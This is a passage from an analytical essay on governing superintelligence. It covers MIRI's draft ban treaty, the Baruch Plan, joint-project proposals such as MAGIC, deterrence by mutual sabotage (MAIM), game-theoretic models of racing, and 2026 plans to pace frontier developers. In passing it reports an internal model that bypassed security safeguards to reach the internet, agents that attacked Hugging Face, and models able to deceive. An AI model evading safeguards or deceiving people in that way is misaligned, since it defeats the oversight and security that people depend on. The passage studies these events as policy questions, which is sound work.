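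Yudkowsky and Soares rely more on persuasion. In *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, on their book's website, they argue that no leader who understood the danger would want to cheat, since the winner would die with everyone else. They admit that some country might gamble if it saw a 95% chance of great wealth and power and a 5% chance of killing everyone. The median AI researcher puts the risk at 5% or 10%, which is much closer to that gamble than to certain death. Unless leaders become far more worried than the typical expert, the agreement will have to depend heavily on inspections and penalties.

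### How much support there is

The best-known public appeal for a ban is the Statement on Superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute launched on 22 October 2025. It calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence, at least until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. The early signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, Prince Harry, and Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, according to Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) and the organisers. The institute had counted 134,015 signatures by June 2026.

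The institute also published an American poll, which Hardin (2026) describes in *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition*. Of the respondents, 64% thought nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe and controllable, 73% wanted robust regulation, and 5% supported the unregulated status quo. Max Tegmark, the institute's president, concluded that "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". The poll does not show this, because people who reject the status quo may want something much milder than a ban, and others may have had no opinion. The 64% figure is more relevant, though it comes from a campaigning organisation.

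Signing the statement also does not mean accepting MIRI's draft. The statement has no compute limits, chip searches or restrictions on publishing, and support might fall once people saw what enforcement involved. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who signed it, regards it as a requirement for adequate safety measures rather than a ban in the usual sense.

Barrett (2026), in *Sanders unveils bill to ban AI 'superintelligence'*, reports that a US congressional bill unveiled in September would permanently ban superintelligence and create a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence. Without a matching Chinese law, the halt would be unilateral, and MIRI expects such a halt to last about six months.

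When Scher and colleagues republished the draft in July 2026, they still wrote that the political will for it did not exist. They suggest working toward a treaty in stages. The first consists of joint declarations, domestic tracking of chips and early research on verification. In the second, the two powers would set up secure communication channels and warn each other of large training runs. Negotiations on binding limits would come only in the third.

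Some of the early steps have begun. In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI incidents and hold a regular dialogue (*US, China agree on AI incident channel*, 2026). The channel was still in development in November, when EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* reported that the governments also planned to exchange methods for testing advanced models. Later that month Trump and Xi agreed that humans should stay involved in major military decisions, but neither side explained how this would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

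Some observers think the two governments could go further. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, argue that mutual restraint is the rational choice for each. Fudenberg and Koh's model gives this some support if both sides believe the danger is high and can see what the other is doing. The Atlantic Council's *Don’t count on Trump and Xi to slow down AI* (2026) is more cautious, but does not rule out a slowdown. By MIRI's plan, the two governments are somewhere in the first two stages, at least one stage away from a limit on training.

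## A joint international project and deterrence by sabotage

MIRI's draft treaty would stop every developer at the same point. Governments could instead build superintelligence together and ban everyone else from trying, or each could threaten to sabotage a rival's project before it succeeded. Supporters of both ideas draw on nuclear history, and the failure of the first attempt at joint nuclear control is still relevant to the newer plans.

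### The Baruch Plan

*International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) lists seven plans for controlling atomic energy internationally, from the physicist Niels Bohr's in July 1944 to two rival plans in June 1946. American officials and scientists wrote one of them, the Acheson-Lilienthal report, in March 1946. They doubted that inspectors and police could control atomic energy. According to a history from Y-12, an American nuclear weapons plant, they proposed an Atomic Development Authority that would own all the world's fissile material, the uranium and plutonium that bombs need. It would also do its own research because, as Los Alamos National Laboratory explains, an agency that only policed others would not know enough to recognise new threats.

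President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to take the plan to the United Nations. Baruch accepted most of it but added penalties, which the report had left out to avoid suggesting distrust of the Soviet Union. In a speech on 14 June 1946, he demanded "immediate and certain" punishment for violations, according to OSTI, an office of the US Department of Energy. Under his proposal, no country could use its Security Council veto to escape punishment. Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project* records that the Soviet Union, which did not yet have a bomb, insisted on keeping its veto.

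The two governments also disagreed about the order of events, with each asking the other to take the early risk. The United States wanted to keep its bombs until it was satisfied that the controls worked. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, wanted countries to ban and destroy atomic weapons first.

The Baruch Plan might have failed even with a compromise on the veto. Stalin had started a crash programme to build a bomb in August 1945, ten months before Baruch's speech. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* quotes Gromyko, who said forty years later that Stalin would never have given up his own bomb and knew that Truman would not give up American ones. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949.

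An AI agreement would face the same problem of who stops first, and the leading country has the most to lose. MIRI's draft avoids the Baruch Plan's dispute over the veto by letting both powers keep one, which makes the treaty easier to sign but much harder to enforce.

### Three plans for who builds

Several newer plans revive parts of the 1946 proposals. *Multinational AGI Consortium (MAGIC)* (Hausenloy, Miotti and Dennis, 2023) proposes giving one institution a worldwide monopoly on advanced AI. The Oxford blueprint (Abecassis and colleagues) calls for middle-sized powers to create their own frontier developer. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) combines an inspection agency, an agreement on chips and a partnership led by the United States.

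| Plan | Who may build frontier AI | Who decides | Who is shut out |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | One institution | Its member states, under a treaty that does not yet have voting rules | Every company and national project above the limit |
| Oxford blueprint | Today's developers and one new joint project | The founding members, with appointed managers running the project | Nobody, though outsiders have no guaranteed access to the project's models |
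| Belfield's scheme | At first, companies under certified national rules; later, mainly the partnership | National regulators, whom an international agency checks; the US and its allies run the partnership | Countries without certified rules cannot import advanced chips; US adversaries stay outside the partnership until a late stage |

### One institution with a monopoly

MAGIC would control large AI training runs much as the Atomic Development Authority would have controlled uranium. Member countries would order their cloud companies to refuse any training run outside MAGIC above a set limit. Hausenloy and colleagues suggested 10²⁴ FLOP. Member countries would also restrict exports of AI chips, chip designs and chip-making equipment to countries that did not join or broke the rules.

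The institution's scientists would start with models as capable as the best of the day, which in 2023 meant GPT-4. They would look for designs that people can understand and whose behaviour has provable limits. They would build something more capable only after proving one of these designs safe, and would stop and wait if they could not. The early products would be tools for particular scientific problems, like AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, and all members would share them.

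For security, staff would work in separate groups on hardware with no internet connection. They could go to prison for leaking secrets and could not take similar jobs after leaving. Hausenloy and colleagues suggest Singapore as a site because it has good relations with both the United States and China. In *Taking control*, Miotti and Wasil (2023) add an emergency "kill switch" for halting training or withdrawing a model already in use. Regulators would hold regular drills to measure how long this takes.

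A monopoly would have no rival and so less reason to cut corners. But Hausenloy and colleagues acknowledge that one institution would probably try fewer ideas than many competing groups, so they would accept a network of up to about ten coordinated laboratories. The monopoly's safety research could also be dangerous if it leaked, because a method for getting more ability out of a small, well-understood model might make a large, poorly understood one far more capable.

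The plan has become harder to carry out. By Belfield's figure, GPT-4 had already used about 20 times the suggested limit, and anyone can now download models that exceed it. If MAGIC opened now, it would have a monopoly on new training runs above the limit, but others would still have models of that size. Hausenloy and colleagues would lower the limit as training methods improved, which would bring more ordinary computing under the ban.

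They leave political feasibility aside, though they imagine that the United States and a small group of other countries might begin with national bans. Their precedent is the Montreal Protocol, under which governments phased out ozone-destroying chemicals. The comparison is rather generous to their proposal, because manufacturers had a substitute for those chemicals. Nobody can yet offer a safe substitute for frontier AI, and the institution's whole purpose would be to find one.

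The most important missing detail is how members would decide that a model was safe enough to build. A member that expected to gain from a more capable model would have a reason to accept weaker proof of safety. A single project would also concentrate power, as discussed earlier in the case of Mythos Preview. It might still be an improvement for most countries, which currently have no say.

### A developer for the middle powers

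Abecassis and colleagues worry more about countries being left out. They think countries without frontier AI must either depend on American or Chinese models, which the supplier can cut off, or avoid those models and fall behind. A cutoff looked more realistic in June 2026, when the US government ordered Anthropic to block foreign nationals from its two newest models.

They propose a joint project of what they call "AI bridge powers", countries with good researchers and some computing power but too little to keep up alone. They cite CERN, the European physics laboratory, and Airbus, the aircraft maker, as precedents. Members would contribute money, chips, data or staff and get licences to use the resulting models. The project would have a few core sites, and its managers could make decisions without every member's agreement.

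They project that the leading training run will cost $6.6 billion in 2028 and the computing cluster for it $20.6 billion. The European Union plans to have five "gigafactories" by 2027, each with at least 100,000 AI chips. Together, those half a million chips would in theory be enough for a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's. But members would have to give up other uses for the chips, and the frontier will have advanced by then. Abecassis and colleagues reply that a partnership could get close to the frontier with less money by choosing its methods well, as DeepSeek did.

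The project would make its members only partly independent of the United States. Most of the chips would be American designs, so the US government could still block their sale. Members would reduce their reliance on American models long before they reduced their reliance on American hardware.

The blueprint adds a developer without restraining any others, which is awkward for the argument about existential risk. The added risk may be small, since most of the extra risk in the 2013 race model comes from the first few teams. A public project also has no shareholders demanding quick profits, so its promise to move carefully might be easier to believe than a company's. Abecassis and colleagues hope that a responsible project would attract researchers and push other developers to compete on safety. This is close to Amodei's defence of founding Anthropic and has the same weakness.

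Another possible benefit is that if the United States and China negotiated limits, a group with its own frontier models could demand to take part and would have something to give up in return.

### Inspectors, chips and an American-led partnership

Belfield wants a system built in stages, starting with national rules for training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP. Before such a run, companies would at first have to report it, later to assess its risks, and eventually to get a regulator's approval. An International AI Agency, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, would check that national regulators were doing their job.

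A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to accept this. Like the Non-Proliferation Treaty, it would offer access to a technology in exchange for controls on it. Every advanced chip would be registered, and auditors would visit randomly chosen owners to check that the chips were still there. In one proposed check, an auditor sends a mathematical puzzle to a random chip. A late answer suggests the chip may be busy with an undeclared training run, and the auditor learns nothing else about the owner's work.

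The partnership would begin as a pilot project between the United States, its allies and their companies. If it went well, they would increase its funding, merge the remaining projects into it and finally seek agreements with adversaries. Belfield thinks this would be safer and more legitimate than leaving frontier AI to big technology companies or to one country.

Belfield makes a good case that chips are a better basis for control than nuclear goods. Each item that the Nuclear Suppliers Group restricts has between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three. The approach is also gradual, so the earlier stages would still be useful if a later one failed.

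But the offer of chips works best on countries that cannot make their own, and China is building its own supply chain. Beijing would have to accept inspections while the United States and its allies pooled their best laboratories in a project it could not join. That is uncomfortably close to the Soviet Union's position in 1946. The early steps are also easier to undo than Belfield expected. In January 2025 President Trump revoked the 2023 executive order that was one of the main sources of the 10²⁶ threshold. Belfield concedes that the scheme would be much less attractive if better algorithms, or training across scattered sites, made huge data centres unnecessary.

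### How mutual sabotage would work

Deterrence can start without an institution. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) set out the idea in *Superintelligence Strategy* and called it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit; Eric Schmidt used to run Google; and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

The argument for deterrence by sabotage begins with the possibility that a superintelligence might invent weapons too quickly for any rival of the first country to have one to keep up, and might even find a way to disable a rival's nuclear forces. The rival could not rely on a promise that this would never happen, so it would sabotage the project before completion, even at some risk of war. If both sides expect this, neither gains by trying to pull far ahead.

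A state would begin with spying and small acts of covert sabotage. If the project continued, the state could move on to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres and, as a last resort, to attacks on targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the early steps would be a strong enough warning to make the later ones unnecessary.

The name echoes mutual assured destruction, but MAIM depends on acting first, whereas a nuclear power threatens to retaliate after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, compare MAIM to the campaign against Iran's nuclear programme and say it only has to work for some years, until states can set up something more stable.

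Hendrycks and colleagues expect states to behave roughly like this anyway. They recommend that governments make it less dangerous by agreeing on warnings, placing data centres far from cities, allowing inspections and perhaps installing switches that several countries could use to turn a project off. People who doubt the prediction may still like some of these measures.

### Visibility and sabotage

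*AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) treats such a standoff as a possible default and says it would be stable only if each side could see and sabotage the other's projects well enough. The paper also lists precedents, including cyberattacks on Iran's nuclear programme and Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's.

A large data centre is fairly easy to spot, but it is much harder to tell what its chips are doing. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, point out that a state might hide a project underground or spread it across many sites. Even a spy inside the company could misjudge a new model, since its own developers often cannot predict what it will be able to do.

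Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies will watch rival projects whether or not anyone supports MAIM, and that security at most AI laboratories is lax. They also argue that poor visibility into rival projects makes any race to superintelligence dangerous, with or without deterrence. That is true, but it does not make deterrence work. OpenAI took more than a week to notice what its own agents had done to Hugging Face, so a foreign government might easily miss a dangerous project or attack a harmless one.

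MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) points out that the plan to get better information is circular. A state would threaten sabotage to make its rival accept inspections, but without inspections it cannot tell when the rival has done something that calls for sabotage. The state would have to threaten something other than the dangerous project, and that threat looks much more like blackmail.

Sabotage also has to do enough damage. Frontier data centres cost billions of dollars, give off so much heat that they are difficult to bury, and depend on a supply chain that a powerful state could disrupt for months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja think defending the data centres and their supply chain would take so long that a developer would fall behind.

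MIRI expects sabotage to do little more than delay AI projects. If hackers corrupt a training run, the developer can go back to an earlier saved version. Even Stuxnet, the computer worm that attacked Iran's uranium centrifuges, probably affected only 11% of those it could have reached. In the war games MIRI describes, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept going at a slower pace. North Korea built nuclear weapons despite American cyber sabotage.

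Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a determined state might keep going. They reply that it would have to spend heavily on defences, leaving less for research, and that everyone else would take its refusal to negotiate as a warning. This is a reasonable argument that sabotage could gain time, but a less convincing one that it would deter everyone from trying to build superintelligence.

Better defences could make the standoff more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) supports deterrence over racing, partly because deterrence would slow both sides down. But it warns that if projects become resistant to hackers and saboteurs, missile strikes would be the only credible threat left.

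Supporters of MAIM therefore have a reason to keep data centres somewhat vulnerable. This may be the least attractive part of the plan, because a laboratory that a foreign intelligence service can penetrate is probably also easier for criminals to steal from, and nobody can get back a stolen model.

### Red lines and escalation

Hendrycks proposes a red line at an "intelligence recursion", in which thousands of AI systems do AI research with no human researchers involved. This is a fully automated form of the recursive self-improvement described earlier.

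MIRI thinks this comes too late. If such a project could reach superintelligence within days or weeks, a rival would have almost no time to respond. A company could also approach the line gradually, giving AI a slightly larger share of the research each month, so that no single step justified an attack. It is hard to say, for example, how many experiments like the one Claude completed in April 2026 would amount to a recursion.

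Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that the process would take months or years. They add that a threat can work without an exact trigger. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has tested how destructive is sufficient. But an attack that blacks out a country is obvious when it happens, unlike a gradual change in who does a company's research. MIRI would instead set the trigger much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or the building of very large data centres. Spies could monitor such activity, but this limit would also block many useful models.

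Sabotage could also start a war. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US nuclear posture review left open a nuclear response to a serious cyberattack. A Chinese leader might reasonably choose to risk American dominance later rather than nuclear war now. If American officials expected China to make that choice, the threat of sabotage would not deter them.

Iskander Rehman and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, make a different objection, which Hendrycks and Khoja quote. A country loses its project whether it gives it up or a rival destroys it, so if that is the only penalty, the country might as well try. A stronger deterrent would need some other punishment, and attacks on a country's wider economy or armed forces are far more likely to start a war.

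Hendrycks and Khoja respond that the risk of war comes from superintelligence rather than MAIM. A country with a weak AI industry, such as Russia, might choose preventive war if it lost hope of sabotaging or stealing its rivals' models. Agreed warnings and limited first steps could give leaders a way to back down. That seems right if a race is already under way, but avoiding the race would be better still.

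Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, puts rough numbers on the prediction, assuming that the United States leads and China considers sabotage.

| Step, assuming the earlier ones happen | Delaney's estimate |
|---|---|
| China expects to lose nearly all its power if the US alone has superintelligence | 70% |
| Chinese sabotage delays American AI by at least six months | 60% |
| The US backs down rather than risk a world war | 60% |

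Multiplying the three probabilities gives about 25%, which Delaney describes as the chance that these dynamics slow AI by six months or more. But by the table's definitions, the chance of that delay is 42%, and 25% is the chance that the delay happens and the United States also backs down. The difference, 17%, is the chance that sabotage causes the delay but the United States does not back down. The danger of a wider war is greatest in that case.

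Two proposals from RAND researchers would reduce tensions by making countries less vulnerable to attack. Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* that the United States should make its AI industry more resilient, so that an attack on it would achieve less. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* recommends combining resilience with mutual restraint and assurances, as an alternative to threats of preventive war. Resilience would also make a reckless project harder to stop, so this approach suits people who worry more about war than about misalignment.

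### What kind of game is it?

States need threats to punish cheating if each would race even when it was sure that the other had stopped. But if each would rather stop as long as the other does too, as *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues, reassurance might be enough.

Katzke and Futerman start from the racers' own assumption, that superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, and argue that even the country that wins the race could lose its security or its democracy. The prospect of such an advantage gives a rival good reason to attack the project before it succeeds. The advantage also requires extremely fast progress, since others would otherwise catch up, and that leaves little time to learn how to control the system. Finally, an AI that could defeat every foreign army would let the few people in charge of it overthrow their own government.

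This table puts their argument into numbers. The first number in each cell is what the United States gets and the second is what China gets.

| Trust dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 2 |
| US races | 2, 0 | 1, 1 |

If China holds back, the United States gets 10 by holding back too and 2 by racing. If China races, the United States gets 0 by holding back and 1 by racing. Each side does best by matching the other, so there are two Nash equilibria, one where both hold back and one where both race. Both sides prefer the one where they hold back.

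In a prisoner's dilemma, racing alone has the highest payoff. The next table raises that payoff from 2 to 12, a number invented for illustration, and leaves everything else the same.

| Prisoner's dilemma | China holds back | China races |
|---|---|---|
| US holds back | 10, 10 | 0, 12 |
| US races | 12, 0 | 1, 1 |

Now the United States does better by racing, whatever China does, and the same is true for China. Both race and get 1, although they could each have had 10.

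Suppose the United States believes there is a probability q that China is holding back. In the trust dilemma, holding back is worth 10q on average and racing is worth 2q + (1 − q), or 1 + q. Holding back is better when q is above 1/9, or about 11%. Even inspectors who miss many violations could provide that much confidence. In the prisoner's dilemma, racing is worth 1 + 11q, which is more than 10q for every possible q, so even perfect proof that China was complying would not persuade the United States to comply.

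Inspections can still solve a prisoner's dilemma if they stop cheats from winning. Suppose inspectors catch a secret race with probability v, early enough for the other country to start racing too, so both get 1. If an undetected cheat gets T, cheating is worth T(1 − v) + v on average. That is less than the 10 for holding back when v is above (T − 10)/(T − 1). Inspectors need to catch about 18% of cheats if T is 12, and about 91% if T is 100. In the trust dilemma T is 2, so a country that trusts its partner has no reason to cheat even without inspectors.

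However, the 11% figure is low because, in the first table, holding back alone is barely worse than a race. A government that expected a rival's superintelligence to end its existence might value holding back alone at −20 instead of 0. It would then need to be about 72% sure that its rival would hold back before doing so itself. The game would still be a trust dilemma, but inspectors would have to provide more assurance.

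Katzke and Futerman give an example of how fear of a rival could lead a country to build superintelligence despite the danger. Suppose American leaders see a 10% chance of losing control of their own superintelligence, and a 20% chance that China will build one if the United States does not. If they care only about national survival and consider Chinese dominance as bad as extinction, they will build it. Better evidence that China had stopped would change their decision.

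Leaders may also disagree with Katzke and Futerman about the value of winning. A study reported in the RAND newsletter found that the race could turn into a prisoner's dilemma, because each country fears giving the other a decisive edge. A president who expects to control the technology and benefit from it will see a large payoff in racing while the other country holds back. Evidence about misalignment could therefore matter as much as inspections, since it could convince leaders that winning would be worth little and so turn the prisoner's dilemma into a trust dilemma.

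Katzke and Futerman also consider why arms control is rare even when both sides would benefit. Inspectors have to see enough to detect cheating, but what they see may help them plan an attack. They think a superintelligence project would be easy to tell apart from ordinary AI, so inspectors could check for one without learning many military secrets. That now looks doubtful, because the prototype behind most of the Hugging Face attack was about the size of the model OpenAI was selling to the public. A developer can also use the same chips for a dangerous experiment and a customer's request. Inspectors could more easily check for a superintelligence project without learning military secrets if governments kept military AI out of the largest training centres, as Katzke and Futerman suggest.

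### Shared compute with many off-switches

A proposal published online in 2026 would combine a joint project with deterrence. An international organisation would gather most frontier chips in a few monitored facilities and be the only body permitted to do AI research above a compute threshold. It would use its most advanced AI only for limited purposes, such as making AI safer and improving defences against cyberattacks and engineered diseases. Later, member states would get more computing time for approved uses, in shares based on their population and needs as well as their current strength.

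The organisation would have a strong executive at first, like the European Coal and Steel Community, which put French and German heavy industry under common control in the 1950s. Members could remove the executive, and a large minority could order a pause in development. If a country broke the rules, the organisation could restrict its access to models and then to computing power.

Members would also have ways to stop the organisation itself. A minority of perhaps 30% could switch off its chips remotely. Because the facilities would be far from cities, a country with suitable missiles could destroy them as a last resort without killing many people. These independent controls would make it harder for the organisation's managers to seize power. Joint ownership would also make it harder to hide a national project.

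This resolves the dispute over the veto that divided the governments in 1946, since no country could block action against itself. But it also creates new ways to abuse the system. In an organisation with ten members, any three could switch everything off, and they might threaten to during a trade dispute unrelated to AI. The remote switches would be an obvious target for hackers. An agreement with China would also be much harder to reach than the Coal and Steel Community was, because the Community's six members were all on the same side in the Cold War.

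Persuading the leading powers to join may be even harder than designing the organisation. Under the proposal, France, Britain, the European Union or other willing countries would first form a coalition and announce what kinds of AI development might make them intervene, in the hope that the threat would push the United States and China towards cooperation. Middle powers have some leverage, since ASML, the lithography company, is Dutch. But the plan works only if American and Chinese data centres stay vulnerable to sabotage, and the threat could just as easily lead both countries to fortify them.

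## Pacing the Frontier: the 2026 plans to slow the leading developers

A treaty, a joint project or a threat of sabotage would have to come from governments. In 2026, people inside the companies began asking for limits too, though most wanted pacing rather than a halt.

### The employees' letter

The 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for slowing all frontier developers together, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet. They wrote that the leading companies think they could be close to automating AI research, and that progress might then outrun people's ability to understand or control the results. Society "may need the option to buy time", they said, but the world lacks the tools to do so.

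Some of the signatories have a large say in what the companies train. They include the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, Amodei of Anthropic, and Ilya Sutskever, who now runs Safe Superintelligence. None of the twenty people listed first works for SpaceXAI or a Chinese developer.

Their personal comments differ on who should move first. Sutskever wrote that pacing works only if it is international, and that a bad version could make things worse. John Schulman, an OpenAI co-founder who has since left, wanted companies to start designing the mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

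Leo Gao of OpenAI commented that nobody is willing to stop unilaterally. That may be true of a long stop, but companies have briefly slowed down on their own. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused frontier training in August. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) describes a delay at OpenAI in September, after an internal model bypassed security safeguards to reach the internet, and another at Anthropic in November. Both companies acknowledged that slowing down puts them at a competitive disadvantage.

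### Amodei's three steps

In September Amodei gave two reasons why he had come to favour pacing. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly, he wrote, because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. The second was the Hugging Face incident.

He thinks a slowdown would have made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have used the time well. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone to a significant degree, so researchers could have learned little from them about the dangers of later models. Today's models can do both, and he thinks an extra year or two of studying them could greatly reduce the risk. This is a fair point about 2023, but people could use the same reasoning to postpone a slowdown indefinitely, since next year's models will always be more informative than this year's.

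His plan has three steps, which companies and governments could take in any order.

1. Each frontier developer gives outside evaluators, such as METR, ongoing access much like an employee's. They check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and assess the training process as well as the finished models.
2. Developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to how fast AI can advance unchecked.
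3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, as far as they can verify compliance. The United States keeps its export controls on chips in the meantime.

The first step is to embed evaluators in the AI companies, much as supervisors sometimes work inside the banks they oversee. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. The other steps depend on it, because a company's promise to go slowly means little if nobody outside can check its pace.

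### Five principles for a law

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 30 November 2026) outlines a law built on five principles. Michael Parekh (2026) notes in *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* that the law would apply only to companies at or near the frontier.

1. Companies would assess the risks of each new frontier model when they start training it or using it internally, and would disclose serious incidents.
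2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, would test the models. The government could block a release, and also a training run or internal use.
3. Every frontier developer would have to admit embedded evaluators.
4. A developer would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to improve future ones. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.
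5. An agency could stop the training or use of a model that reached a set level of capability without matching improvements in safety and security.

Parekh thinks the second and fifth principles together come close to a licence to train and received less attention than they deserved. That seems right. Most safety rules for AI concern products, but this law would let an agency stop a company from making a model.

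But the law would not limit the number of developers. Amodei still opposes a pause, which he calls "both infeasible and undesirable". He does not want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he believes developers can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Anthropic alone would decide when it had reached that point, just as OpenAI decides under its Charter when to step aside for a rival.

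Amodei also writes of "a sizable number of actors that can build powerful AI", while most supporters of a halt base their case for limiting who builds it on the claim that only a few can. If he is right, many others could still build it after a careful developer withdrew.

### How a waiting period changes three generations

Suppose a developer needs six months to build its next model with the help of its current one, and that each new model doubles the speed of research. Without a waiting period, the next three generations take 6, 3 and 1.5 months.

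With a 60-day wait before researchers can use each new model, the first still takes six months, because the developer already uses its present one. When the first is ready, researchers must keep using the old model for about two months. In that time they do two of the six months' work on the second model, then finish the remaining four at double speed in two months. The second model therefore takes four months instead of three. By the same reasoning, the third takes 2.5 months instead of 1.5.

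| Rule | First generation | Second | Third | Total, in months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No wait | 6 | 3 | 1.5 | 10.5 |
| 14 days | 6 | 3.25 | 1.75 | 11 |
| 60 days | 6 | 4 | 2.5 | 12.5 |
| 90 days | 6 | 4.5 | 3 | 13.5 |
| 60 days, with all capability research stopped during the wait | 6 | 5 | 3.5 | 14.5 |

Each wait delays research by only half its length here, because the old model works at half the speed of the new one. If each model sped up research by 20%, a 60-day wait would delay it by ten days. The delay is therefore small while AI contributes little to research, and grows as AI contributes more.

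A waiting period also prevents the most extreme kind of acceleration. Without one, each generation in this example takes half as long as the last (6 + 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 months and so on), so an unlimited number would fit into twelve months. A 60-day wait rules this out because researchers can only use models that are at least two months old. Amodei compares the wait to a control rod, which slows the reaction in a nuclear reactor.

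Real research would not double in speed so neatly, since experiments need chips and time however clever the AI is. Two more realistic estimates use a model of AI progress from the AI Futures Project. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, estimate that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by about four months and a 14-day wait would delay it by 37 days. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay two earlier milestones, the full automation of AI research by about two months and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months.

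The two analyses agree fairly well, but this is weak confirmation because they rely on the same model. Both suggest that the wait would gain far less time than the year or two Amodei hopes for. Lifland also optimistically assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement. Amodei's rule covers only models with "significantly greater capabilities", so a developer might avoid it by upgrading its research model in many small steps.

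Evaluators would also have to decide what counts as improving future models. Anthropic's version of the wait allows safety and security work from the first day, but a model that speeds up experiments for the safety team could easily help the capabilities team too. Evaluators would need to look closely at what the model was doing to tell safety work from capabilities work.

### What the companies did voluntarily

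Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait as an experiment. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) interprets the gap between 14 days and the recommended 60 to 90 as a sign of pressure on the company from investors and competitors. This is a strong illustration of claim 4, because even the leading developer whose CEO proposed the rule has adopted less than a quarter of the recommended wait, and its rivals have not adopted any.

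Anthropic also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January at the earliest, to improve security and alignment. Lifland's group calculates that this would delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though it thinks the actual delay would be slightly longer. The effect is small because research continues while training is postponed.

The company's other measures may matter more. According to Parekh, Anthropic is moving over 100 technical staff from capabilities to alignment and security, in addition to dozens who had already moved. It has stopped general releases of new frontier models until it has better classifiers for detecting misuse. It has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Anthropic can reverse most of this at any time, but researchers who spend six months on alignment will still have done that work.

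Whether rivals copy the 14-day wait will be a good test of the "race to the top". Amodei says recruitment is one way this race works. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them, and says those companies then become much more interested in those practices. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates name whatever they think Anthropic wants to hear. Even if they are all sincere, recruitment is more likely to spread practices that are easy to adopt than ones that would make a company fall behind its rivals.

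OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, on the same day. In it, Altman and Brockman call for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Developers would raise the limits as they proved their safeguards. Parekh points out that the essay gives government no role and includes no waiting period or means of enforcement. According to Kanchwala's *'We Are Unapologetically On Team Humanity'*, Altman has also warned against leaving AI power with a few entities. This may be one reason he prefers shared standards to restrictions on who can build.

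### The AI Futures Project's alternatives

The AI Futures Project wants a much longer slowdown. Lifland writes that the best course would be to pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the United States is serious. The two countries would then negotiate a deal, which could be the group's own "Plan A", which sets an international pace for AI development as part of a broader set of policies, or a halt like the one in MIRI's draft treaty. If China's leaders were determined to race regardless, the United States would resume development as slowly as it could without losing, and try to slow China by other means.

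Lifland's group disagrees with Amodei mainly about how long the safety research will take. Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks very small. Lifland's group expects this to take many years, because it does not think anyone is a year or two away from knowing with confidence how to align a superintelligence. If the group is right, careful evaluators and short waits would postpone the risk without removing it, and only an international deal would give researchers enough time.

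In August, Lifland and colleagues set out four options for the United States to use before any such deal.

The simplest plan is a temporary pause on making frontier models more capable. A government could enforce it by requiring developers to use all their compute to run models for customers.

The second option divides up each company's compute. For example, at least 70% would go to customers and at least 25% to safety research, and the company would have to publish the code and results from the safety share. That would leave at most 5% for everything else. Five percent of OpenAI's estimated compute at the end of 2025 is about 87,000 H100-equivalents. By the rough calculation used earlier, a training run the size of GPT-6 Astra's would occupy all of these chips for about ten months, leaving none for secret experiments.

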